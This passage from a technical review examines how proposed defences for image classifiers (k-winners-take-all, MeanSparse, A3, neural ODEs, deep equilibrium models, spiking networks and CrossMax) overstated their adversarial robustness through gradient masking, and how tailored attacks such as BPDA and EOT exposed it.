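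A hundred steps of this attack take two million gradient computations per image. The attack reduced the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's from a claimed 50.7% to 0.16%. The 50.7% comes from the original table; Tramèr and colleagues give it as 50.0%.

Xiao and colleagues may still be right that BPDA would fail against k-WTA. The averaging attack doesn't test this claim because it uses no smooth approximation of k-WTA, and Tramèr and colleagues left finding one to the reader. They also suggested computing adversarial examples on a copy of the network with a larger γ and a less jagged loss, then transferring them to the sparser network.

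### Why adversarial training got worse

The adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ReLU kept 43.6% accuracy in the original tests. That figure is probably about right, since *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports 44.28% under AutoAttack for a similar network. The k-WTA network kept only 0.16% accuracy, so changing the activation function removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

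As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was too weak. Here it was ordinary PGD, which fails because of the jumps in the activation function, so the worst adversarial examples never entered the training data. The loss on the training examples still falls as expected, so the training run shows no sign of the problem.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected from the swings in the loss that k-WTA's jumps create adversarial examples where a ReLU network would be confidently right, because a large enough jump in the logits can change the label. They did not measure how often this happens. Using the averaged attack in adversarial training could in principle repair the training, but it would require about 200,000 times as many gradient computations per image as ten-step PGD.

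### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, which appeared in 2024, also removes information from a network's activations, but much less of it. It works on a network that has already had adversarial training and leaves the weights alone. Alongside the activation functions it inserts an operator that replaces any feature value a close to that feature's mean μ by the mean itself:

$$s(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le T \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

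For example, with a mean of 2.0 and a threshold T of 0.3, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while 2.4 stays the same. The inventors reasoned that small variations around the mean matter little for classifying clean images but carry much of an attacker's perturbation, so removing them should weaken the attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

The operator also interferes with gradients. Its slope is zero within the threshold, so a feature there contributes nothing to the gradient. But if the attacker pushes the feature slightly past the threshold, it jumps back to its full value and affects the logits again. The gradient that PGD follows doesn't reflect this jump, even when the push would help the attack.

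The weights are the same with and without the operator, so the comparison isolates the effect of the architecture well. RobustBench lists two such pairs for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The last column gives the accuracy under AutoAttack's two versions of PGD when the attacker adds BPDA.

| Pictures | Base network | Base, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
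|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Clean accuracy dropped by less than 0.1 points in each pair, as the inventors intended. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.01 to 2.11 points, but BPDA lowered accuracy by more than that gain each time. On ImageNet, the inventors reported a rise of only 0.08 points, from 59.56% to 59.64%, even before anyone attacked the operator.

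These figures don't prove that MeanSparse makes networks less robust, because they are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. For the first pair, the true robust accuracy is at most 71.07% for the base network and at most 68.94% for the modified one. The true values could be 67% and 68%, in which case MeanSparse would have helped. Proving that one network is more robust than another requires a lower bound for the first that exceeds the upper bound for the second, and attacks can't provide lower bounds.

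MeanSparse's original figure of 72.08% was at least 3.14 points too high. For MeanSparse to come out ahead, AutoAttack would have to have missed adversarial examples for more than 2.13% of the test images on the base network. That seems unlikely. Among single networks of conventional design on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, no later or stronger attack has lowered the AutoAttack figure by more than 0.13 points, although few people may have tried hard. BPDA also has nothing to replace in the base network, so there it reduces to ordinary PGD, which AutoAttack already includes. So when both networks face attacks of the same type, the base network does better.

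The other two pairs are closer. AutoAttack would need to have missed just over 0.61% of pictures for the WideResNet-94-16 and 0.42% for the CIFAR-100 network. An additional attack lowered the CIFAR-100 base network's accuracy by only 0.01 points. This again favours the network without the operator, but a real difference of half a point in either direction would be hard to detect this way.

### A sparse layer without jumps

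An activation can set small values to zero without any jump. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) uses soft thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount λ and stops at zero:

$$\mathcal{T}_\lambda(a) = \mathrm{sign}(a)\,\max(|a|-\lambda,\,0)$$

With λ = 0.3, a value of 0.2 becomes 0 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.1. The function is flat around zero, as with MeanSparse, but outside that range its output moves away from zero gradually instead of jumping.

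The researchers attacked this layer with BPDA, replacing it with the identity in the backward pass so that its flat region no longer blocked the gradient. The network's robustness stayed about the same. This is fairly good evidence that the robustness doesn't come from blocked gradients, because an attack of the same type erased the gains from MeanSparse. However, the test covers only one choice of replacement for the backward pass.

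They also estimated slopes by changing the input slightly and compared these with the computed gradient. The two agreed, and the error did not grow with the number of layers. This check is less informative because the two slopes would also agree on a k-WTA network if the change in input were small enough to stay on one plateau, so agreement does not rule out jumps beyond it.

### Activation amplification and attenuation

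The plug-in module from June 2026, A3 for short, grew partly out of the failure of k-WTA. Its inventors wanted to weaken harmful features, but they avoided picking the k largest because that choice is not differentiable. In its place they use a learned mask. The module sits near the end of the network and works on channels, the separate maps of features that a convolutional layer produces:

1. It averages each channel of the activations z over the picture and multiplies the averages by a learned matrix. The result is one score u per channel.
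2. It turns each score into a mask value m between 0 and 1, nearly always close to one end.
3. It adds up the size of the activations in all channels, s₁, and in the masked channels only, s₂, and computes f = ln(1 + s₂)/ln(1 + s₁).
4. It multiplies channels with m = 1 by 1 − f, and channels with m = 0 by f.

If the total s₁ is 1,000 and the masked channels account for half of it, f is 0.90. The masked channels then shrink to a tenth of their size and the others to nine tenths.

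During training the network also runs with the sign reversed, so the module amplifies the activations. Two extra loss terms compare the versions. One penalises the network if the loss on attacked pictures with weakened activations is higher than the loss on clean pictures with amplified activations. The other pulls the logits for clean and attacked pictures together. A3 therefore changes the training as well as the architecture, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* includes a test that helps to separate their effects. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 with the module, then switched the module off, which leaves an ordinary ResNet-18 with different weights. They also trained a version with a hard mask of ones and zeros. All the networks in the table had adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

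| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without A3 | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, hard mask | 50.10% | 46.83% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 57.01% | 47.28% |

The full method gains 9.50 points under PGD but only 3.00 under AutoAttack. The paper emphasises a 4.99-point gain, which is for a set of attacks that excludes AutoAttack. Of the 3.00 points gained under AutoAttack, 2.44 remain when the module is off, so they come from the training. Switching the module on adds 8.14 points under PGD and 0.56 under AutoAttack. Because the module helps much more against PGD than against AutoAttack, the stronger test, its main effect is probably to make PGD less effective rather than to make the network more robust.

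The formula for the mask suggests one possible cause. It simplifies to

$$m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+g_1-g_2)/\tau}}$$

where g₁ and g₂ are random noise and τ is a temperature, which the inventors set to 0.1. The mask is differentiable, as they wanted, but at this temperature it is nearly a step. At a score of 1, leaving out the noise, its slope is about 0.0005, compared with 0.20 at a temperature of 1. An attacker's gradient therefore contains almost no information about how to flip the mask, although flipping it would change a channel's size severalfold. The gradient still flows through the activations themselves, so any masking is only partial.

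The researchers checked for gradient masking. They ran PGD for up to 200 steps, raised the budget to as much as 64/255, and confirmed that Square Attack was the weakest part of AutoAttack. The results were all consistent with a network that has useful gradients, and k-WTA would have failed the Square Attack check. But none of these attacks was tailored to the module. A tailored attack could keep the temperature at 0.1 in the forward pass and use 1 in the backward pass, a form of BPDA. If the noise stays on during testing, the attack could also average over it.

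Earlier modules of this type give some reason for caution. The same paper retested two from 2021, CAS and CIFS, which suppress whole channels. Each raised the adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD, to 48.93% and 49.45% respectively, but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 43.40% and 43.65%. A3 beats the plain ResNet-18 by 3.00 points under AutoAttack. However, BPDA lowered the accuracy of the three MeanSparse networks by 2.18 to 3.14 points, so a tailored attack of similar strength could erase most or all of A3's lead.

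## Networks that solve equations or fire in spikes

In some networks, the whole method of computation, rather than a single unusual layer, makes gradients awkward to use. Neural ODEs and deep equilibrium models find their output with a numerical solver, and spiking networks communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. Each design has looked robust in tests using gradients that poorly reflected the network's actual behaviour.

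### Neural ODEs

A residual network computes each layer by adding a correction to the previous one, so that xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + f(xₖ). A neural ODE, short for ordinary differential equation, turns these separate corrections into continuous change:

$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt} = f(x(t)), \qquad x(0) = \text{input}, \quad x(T) = \text{output}$$

Here f is a small neural network, and a solver follows the curve from time 0 to time T in steps. With the simplest solver, the Euler method, and steps of length 1, the result is a residual network again.

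Researchers expected neural ODEs to be robust partly because solution curves that start from different points never cross. In one dimension, this keeps a curve between its neighbours. However, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* that the neighbours may still move far apart. Their counterexample is an ODE that leaves its input unchanged. Its curves never cross, but any perturbation reaches the output unchanged.

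Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, looked for a stronger guarantee. Their block has two sets of features, x and z, which act on each other through the same weights W with opposite signs:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^\top z - \gamma x)$$

Without the activation σ and the small damping factor γ, these equations describe a rotation, which preserves all distances. For the full block, Huang and colleagues prove Lyapunov stability, meaning that for any δ there is a radius such that inputs within that radius of each other lead to outputs within δ of each other, however long the block runs. The theorem does not give the size of the radius, which may be much smaller than 8/255. The theorem also requires γ to be above zero, but the experiments set it to zero.

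The researchers trained two such networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. SONet uses the stable block throughout, while SOBlock uses it only as the first layer of a ten-layer residual network. For comparison, they trained an ordinary ten-layer residual network with TRADES. The perturbation budget was 0.031, about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
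| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet10 with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Under 20-step PGD, both ODE networks seemed more robust than the adversarially trained network, and they had much higher clean accuracy. But the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack fooled SOBlock on every image. The PGD results also hinted at a problem, because SOBlock did far better than SONet under 1,000 steps even though only SOBlock's first layer has the stability property.

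Huang and colleagues traced the misleading PGD results to solvers that choose their own step size. Their default solver, Dopri5, works as follows:

1. It makes two estimates of the next point on the curve, one more accurate than the other.
2. It divides the difference between them by a tolerance, which gives an error score.
3. If the score is at most 1, it accepts the step. Otherwise it goes back and tries again.
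4. It multiplies the step size h by about 0.9 × (1/score)^(1/5), within set limits, and uses the result for the next attempt.

If the score is 0.5, the solver makes its next step about 3% longer, and if it is 3, the solver retries with a step about 28% shorter. The step sizes therefore depend on the image and shift as the attack changes it. In a plain neural ODE with a tolerance of 0.1, the solver's one intermediate stop was at t = 0.262 after one PGD step and at 0.244 after 1,000. Huang and colleagues argue that such shifts disturb the gradient enough to misdirect PGD.

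To test this, they put the stable block into a larger network and trained it with different solvers. With Dopri5, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 71.20%. With either of two fixed-step solvers, it was 0%. A plain neural ODE scored 42.69% with Dopri5 and 0% with fixed steps.

The choice of solver clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because CW also follows a gradient through Dopri5 and it succeeded. One important difference between CW and PGD is the loss. CW and SPSA used the gap between the correct logit and the best wrong one, while PGD used cross-entropy, which becomes flat when a network is very confident. Running PGD with the logit gap would have helped to separate the effects of solver and loss. Making the solver's tolerance a hundred times stricter lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 71.20% to 63.87%.

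Adversarial examples exist for both networks, whatever the mechanism. SOBlock has 0% robust accuracy, the same as an ordinary network trained on clean images. SONet kept 11.20% under CW, but a narrower version fell to 0%, so SONet's remaining accuracy may well reflect the limits of the attack.

Kang and colleagues proposed a different ODE layer, SODEF, which is meant to shrink perturbations rather than preserve their size. It sits between a network's feature extractor and its final layer. Training pushes the features of each image towards a stable equilibrium, a point towards which nearby curves converge. SODEF runs until time 5, which in the simple case dz/dt = −z would shrink a perturbation to 0.7% of its original size. This helps only while the features stay near the right equilibrium. If an attacker pushes them close enough to an equilibrium of another class, the layer will pull them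 towards the wrong class.

Kang and colleagues added SODEF to a network already trained with TRADES and reported that its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.69% to 57.76%. They also tested a transfer attack from the original network. But Croce, Gowal and colleagues noticed in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) that AutoAttack returns the clean image whenever it fails or the network is already wrong. Most of the transferred images were therefore clean. AutoAttack also doesn't strengthen an adversarial example once the label has changed, so even the successful ones may have been too weak to transfer.

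Croce and colleagues instead ran AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD on the original network for 100 steps, with three different losses, and kept the perturbed images that raised the loss most. On 1,000 test images, SODEF's accuracy under this attack was 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the original network under AutoAttack. With only 1,000 images, the 1.7-point difference is weak evidence that the layer does harm, but the reported gain of about four points disappeared, and the layer doubles the time needed to classify an image.

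### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model, or DEQ, applies a single layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. The final output is a fixed point, z* = f(z*, x), where x is the image, used in every round. For example, if f(z, x) = 0.5z + x and x = 1, starting from z = 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 in the first four rounds, approaching the fixed point 2. Real DEQs usually find the fixed point with a faster solver, such as Broyden's method. Their main attraction is that training needs only as much memory as a single layer.

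Such a fixed point attracts nearby values. If the example starts from z = 2.1 instead of 0, it still ends at 2. Researchers therefore expected DEQs to resist small perturbations. But an attacker changes x, not the starting value of z, and that moves the fixed point. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 moves it from 2 to 2.2, twice the change in the input.

The usual way to get a DEQ's gradient skips the solver's rounds altogether. Differentiating both sides of the fixed-point equation gives the implicit gradient:

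$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} u^*, \qquad u^* = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} u^* + \nabla_z L$$

The computer evaluates all the slopes at z*. The equation for u* is another fixed-point problem, so it runs a solver a second time. In the example, this gives the correct slope of z* with respect to x, 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

The formula is valid only if the forward solver has reached the fixed point. Suppose f(z, x) = 1.5z + x. The fixed point is now −2x, and the formula gives a slope of −2. But applying the layer repeatedly from z = 0 gives x, 2.5x and 4.75x, which move away from the fixed point. If the network stops after three rounds, its true slope is 4.75, so the implicit gradient has the wrong sign and PGD moves the image in the wrong direction.

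In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) adversarially trained a deep equilibrium model about the size of a ResNet-18, with eight solver rounds forwards and seven backwards. The solver never came close to a fixed point. The network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.24%, and its accuracy under PGD with the implicit gradient was slightly higher, at 79.97%. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 5.95%.

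A better gradient comes from unrolling. The attacker takes the state the solver has reached, applies the layer a few more times, and differentiates through those rounds as if they were ordinary layers:

$$\hat{z}_{t} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{z}_{t-1} + \lambda f(\hat{z}_{t-1}, x)$$

The damping factor λ controls how far each round moves. Attacking with this gradient reduced the same network's accuracy to 37.07%. The gradient is also better for training. When Yang and colleagues used it in adversarial training, the solver came within about 4% of a fixed point in eight rounds.

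Even when a DEQ converges, the standard gradient can mislead an attacker because it is computed only for the solver's final state. A defender can read the answer from an earlier state or from the average of all the states. Under one PGD attack on the final state, reading an early state raised accuracy from 37.77% to 75.25% in a DEQ trained with 50 rounds in each direction.

Yang and colleagues therefore attacked the intermediate states as well. One method unrolls from an intermediate state instead of the last one. Another updates an estimate of u alongside z during the forward pass, which gives each round its own gradient. The attacker can use one of these gradients or average them all. With gradients from an intermediate round, accuracy for the early state fell from 75.25% to 12.44%.

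Averaging the states was the more successful defence. The table compares DEQs that use it with ordinary networks of similar size. All four networks had adversarial training, and each DEQ figure is the lowest obtained with any of the gradients.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-Large | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
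| DEQ-XL | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that DEQs are competitive with ordinary networks or slightly more robust. The AutoAttack column supports this for the larger pair, but ten-step PGD reduced both DEQs' accuracy more than AutoAttack did. This is a sign that AutoAttack worked poorly on them, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it overfits to the approximate gradients. The lowest accuracy in each row is 47.12% for the smaller DEQ against 48.51% for the ResNet-18, and 51.70% for the larger DEQ against 52.19% for the WideResNet. Both DEQs are also less accurate on clean images.

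Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of this robustness. A DEQ trained without it had 92.53% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under standard ten-step PGD. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) also describes DEQs as not robust on their own and raises the concern that earlier evaluations relied on inexact gradients.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports DEQs that outperform strong ordinary networks. The method uses randomly chosen intermediate states in the training loss. It also adjusts the input as the solver runs, to make the network's predictions less uncertain, and an attack has to take this extra computation into account. Such designs call for caution, because when Croce and colleagues retested nine defences that run an optimisation or other iterative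 procedure while classifying, all nine were less robust than originally reported.

### Spiking networks

Spiking networks imitate the way nerve cells communicate, mainly because special hardware can run them on very little power. They process an image over several time steps, often four or eight. In the common leaky integrate-and-fire model, each neuron has a potential u that builds up from its input I and leaks away between steps:

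$$u(t) = \lambda\, u(t-1) + I(t), \qquad s(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(t) \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the neuron's potential u reaches the threshold θ, the neuron sends a spike s and u returns to zero. With λ = 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.6, the potential rises to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, so the neuron fires at the third step. Any constant input between 0.572 and 0.666 produces the same spikes.

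This insensitivity is one reason researchers thought spiking networks would be robust. They also expected the leak to help, because it makes the neuron forget old disturbances. But the threshold's slope is zero almost everywhere, which blocks both PGD and training. The standard solution is a form of BPDA that replaces this slope with that of a smooth curve, called a surrogate gradient. A common choice is the arctangent surrogate:

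$$g(v) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha v\right)^2\right]}, \qquad v = u - \theta$$

A curve with a higher sharpness α resembles the real threshold more closely, but its slope is tiny for neurons far from the threshold. At a distance of 1, the slope is 0.092 with α = 2 and 0.010 with α = 20. Multiplying such small slopes over many layers and time steps can make the gradient vanish.

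Many evaluations reused the surrogate from training, but an attacker can choose a different one. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) varied the surrogate on a fixed network and found that the choice critically affected attack success. The arctangent usually worked best, but the worst choice varied from network to network. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) also found stronger attacks by varying the surrogate's shape, and *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) tries several surrogates on each image until one succeeds. The attack in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) doesn't need to know the training surrogate. It adapts its own surrogate to the spread of the neurons' potentials, and it succeeded on 100% of ImageNet images.

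Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, avoided differentiating individual spikes. They first shuffled the order of each neuron's spikes at random. In one network, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images hardly changed, going from 93.03% to 92.55%. The network was therefore using how often neurons fire, not when. An attacker can then ignore time and work with the average firing rate r of each layer:

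$$\nabla_{r_0} L = \left(\prod_{l=1}^{n} \frac{\partial r_l}{\partial I_l}\,\frac{\partial I_l}{\partial r_{l-1}}\right) \nabla_{r_n} L$$

Here r₀ is the image, and the product runs backwards through the n layers. The weights give the slope of each input with respect to the previous layer's rates. The attack estimates the slope of a neuron's rate with respect to its own input by replacing the true staircase with two straight lines. In the example above, the attack's settings give a slope of 0.6 at an input of 0.6, where the true slope is zero.

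The improvement was clearest in single-step attacks at 8/255. For a spiking ResNet-17 with ordinary training, accuracy was about 14.7% under the standard surrogate and about 6.6% under the rate gradient. Five steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 0.1% or less with either gradient, so a tailored attack was hardly necessary. Bu and colleagues also compared six spiking versions of VGG-11 with an ordinary version whose activations they had rounded to a few levels. The single-step attack succeeded more often on every spiking version than on the ordinary one. Under the standard surrogate, the spiking versions had looked about as robust as the ordinary one, and some slightly more so.

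Adversarially trained spiking networks are harder to attack, and weak gradients matter more there. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, developed a surrogate whose sharpness adapts to each neuron. During the attack, they keep a running average of how far each neuron's potential is from the threshold, separately for each image and time step, and set

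$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\text{average of } |u - \theta|}$$

A neuron with an average distance of 0.1 therefore gets a curve ten times as sharp as one with an average distance of 1. The attacker tunes the constant ω. Wang and colleagues proved that this rule keeps the average amount of gradient vanishing below a chosen limit. They also added a small allowance for variation in the distance. Ordinary PGD converged poorly on these networks, so they added a version with momentum and a separate step size for each pixel.

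The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They report the percentage of attacks that succeed. Subtracting it from 100 gives the highest possible accuracy under attack. The standard attack is AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD with the training surrogate.

| Spiking network | Clean | Standard attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.69% | 24.62% | 11.56% |
| TRADES | 81.06% | 33.73% | 20.44% |
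| Adversarial training with a penalty for dense gradients | 77.93% | 39.18% | 23.00% |
| Adversarial training, parallel spiking neurons | 77.37% | 21.51% | 1.44% |
| Adversarial training, random (Poisson) input spikes | 71.81% | 40.45% | 37.16% |

Parallel spiking neurons have no reset and compute all time steps at once. HART, another attack on spiking networks, had left this network with up to 56.57% accuracy because its gradient is based on a different type of neuron. A published attack on spiking networks can therefore be nearly useless against a new variety of them. The rate gradient also did worse than the standard surrogate on the adversarially trained networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons favoured newer gradients because those comparisons used so few PGD steps. Most of the figures here come from 100-step attacks, but even the tailored attack was still finding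 a few more adversarial examples after 1,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues did not test an ordinary network, but the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the DEQ comparison kept 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, and every spiking network in the table scored far lower. The training recipes differ, so the gap isn't a precise measure of the effect of spikes. Wang and colleagues attribute the low robustness to the adversarial training, which typically uses five to ten steps of PGD with the training surrogate and so misses the worst adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all had the same problem.

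The network with random input spikes resisted best. HART reduced its accuracy slightly further than the tailored attack did, to at most 36.40%, which is still below the ResNet-18's. Both attacks averaged only ten random draws per step and ran for 50 steps, so they may have missed adversarial examples. Bu and colleagues saw a related warning sign in their own network with random input spikes, where five steps of PGD succeeded slightly less often than a single step.

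Some researchers still argue that spikes are inherently robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that an undefended spiking residual network, SEW-ResNet, performed about as well under attack as several specialised defences. It attributes this to sparse gradients, because earlier theory bounds an attack's strength by the number of non-zero entries in the gradient. The paper checked the size of the gradients to rule out masking. But a spiking network's usable gradient comes from a surrogate, so its sparsity depends partly on the surrogate's shape. A sparse surrogate gradient can therefore limit the attacks that follow it without reducing the number of adversarial examples. In *Attacking the Spike*, attacks using either of two surrogates had a 100% success rate against a SEW-ResNet on ImageNet.

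*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) focuses on neurons whose potentials lie close to the threshold, because a small perturbation can make them fire or stop them from firing. Its defence moves potentials away from the threshold, which could bring a real gain because flipping a neuron then takes a larger perturbation. But this also weakens any surrogate gradient of fixed sharpness, which would make the network look more robust even if it were not. Wang and colleagues' surrogate widens as neurons move away from the threshold, so a gain that persists under their attack would be much better evidence that the neurons are harder to flip.

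## Noisy, multi-resolution and vision-inspired networks

Other biologically inspired designs imitate how the eye and visual cortex process an image before a person recognises it, for example by blurring it, shifting it and adding noise. Adversarial examples rarely fool people, and the designers hope this early processing is part of the reason.

### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, start from the fact that the eye never delivers a single sharp frame. It makes tiny involuntary movements, and its resolution drops away from the centre of the view, so the brain works from a stream of shifted and blurred versions. Their network receives a similar set in one go:

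1. It shrinks the 32 by 32 picture to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels, and also keeps the full-size version.
2. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour.
3. It enlarges the small versions again and stacks all four, so the first layer receives 12 channels instead of 3.

The coarse versions make attacks harder. Each pixel of the 4 by 4 version summarises a block of 64 original pixels. If it is their average, an attacker who moves each of the 64 up or down by 8 levels at random shifts the average by only about 1 level. To shift it by 8, the attacker has to move the whole block in the same direction. The added noise is also several times larger than the 8/255 budget. But the network still receives the full-size version and can still rely on its fine detail.

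The second component is a set of extra classifiers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of each layer of a ResNet-152, a very deep convolutional network. When they attacked the final layer, the classifiers on most earlier layers still gave the right label. Attacks on early layers also failed to fool the classifiers on late layers. They concluded that combining the layers would make the network hard to fool.

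The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because each attack targeted a single layer and was not optimized to disturb the others. Testing whether one perturbation can fool many layers together requires an attack optimized to do so.

### CrossMax

The usual way to combine classifiers is to average their scores. An attacker can then concentrate on one classifier and drive its score for the wrong class so high that it outweighs the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's alternative, CrossMax, borrows an idea from Vickrey auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and one extravagant bid therefore has limited influence. With $Z_{nc}$ as the score that classifier n gives class c, the rule is

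$$A_{nc} = Z_{nc} - \max_{c'} Z_{nc'}, \qquad B_{nc} = A_{nc} - \max_{n'} A_{n'c}, \qquad Y_c = \mathrm{median}_n\, B_{nc}$$

Step 1 subtracts each classifier's own highest score, so that no classifier dominates because its scores are large. Step 2 subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, so that no class dominates. Step 3 takes the median score for each class, and the class with the highest median wins. For the layers of a single network, which differ in quality, the third-highest score replaces the median.

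In the invented example below, the picture shows a frog and the attacker has fooled only the third classifier. Each cell lists the scores for frog, cat and truck.

| Classifier | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 4, 1 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, 0, −5 |
| 2 | 5, 1, 2 | 0, −4, −3 | 0, −2, −3 |
| 3 (fooled) | 2, 1, 20 | −18, −19, 0 | −18, −17, 0 |
| Combined | Average: 4.3, 2.0, 7.7 | | Median: 0, −2, −3 |

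The average gives truck and CrossMax gives frog. A plain median of the original scores would also have given frog here, but the two subtractions greatly affected accuracy in tests. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks and attacked them at 4/255. Accuracy was 22% with both subtractions, 4% with neither, and 0% with the two in reverse order.

The arithmetic also shows how CrossMax can weaken an attack without making the network harder to fool. The final score for frog is exactly 0 and stays there under any small change to the picture, because two classifiers rank frog first. Its gradient is therefore zero. The final score for truck, −3, comes entirely from the second classifier (2 minus 5), so its gradient gives PGD no information about how to influence the other two. As the attack progresses, a different classifier may supply the median, and the gradient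 then comes from that one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching. Unlike k-winners-take-all, CrossMax causes no jumps in the scores, but the direction that PGD follows can change abruptly.

### The reported accuracy

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their networks at 8/255 with AutoAttack's version for randomised defences, which averages gradients over several random draws. All the networks in the table are ResNet-152s pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs.

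| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| With CrossMax over the layers | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
| Three such networks combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 61.17% | 51.28% |

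The best RobustBench entries were 73.71% for CIFAR-10 and 42.67% for CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported new records on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 they did so even without adversarial training. In *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, a post presenting the paper, Fort estimated that the method used 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so their margin of error is roughly seven or eight points either way, well above the 4.4-point lead over RobustBench's best entry. The comparison was also slightly unfair, since RobustBench's rules, in a copy hosted by ecosyste.ms, require a forward pass with no randomness and would have excluded the network.

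Another result suggests that the attack was not fully effective. The table reports the network's accuracy when the researchers fed the attacked pictures back into it, but the accuracy recorded during the attacks was lower. For the single network with CrossMax over its layers, it was 43.75% on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.12% in the table. This is probably because a network with random noise sometimes mislabels a picture by chance. AutoAttack then counts the picture as broken and moves on, but the network labels it correctly when the noise changes. A better attack would continue until the network mislabeled the picture under most draws of the noise.

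### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) attacked the defence again at the same budget in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, using 100 test images and ten runs. The figures below are from the corrected version of February 2025.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% |
| PGD computed without CrossMax | 32.6% |
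| With EOT, averaging over the network's noise | 27.5% |
| With further tuning | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% under AutoAttack to 14% under the strongest attack.

The largest single drop, 21.4 points, came from leaving CrossMax out when computing the attack. The defence still used CrossMax to classify the resulting images, so CrossMax had only been making adversarial examples harder to find. Averaging over the noise caused a further drop of 5.1 points. The order of the steps affects each one's apparent contribution, but the pattern suggests that CrossMax obstructed the original attack more than the noise did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gradient masking to both, and the original evaluation also failed a unit test for attacks.

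A perturbation that fools one layer may leave the others unaffected, but the result also shows that for most images, some perturbation within the budget fools enough layers at once.

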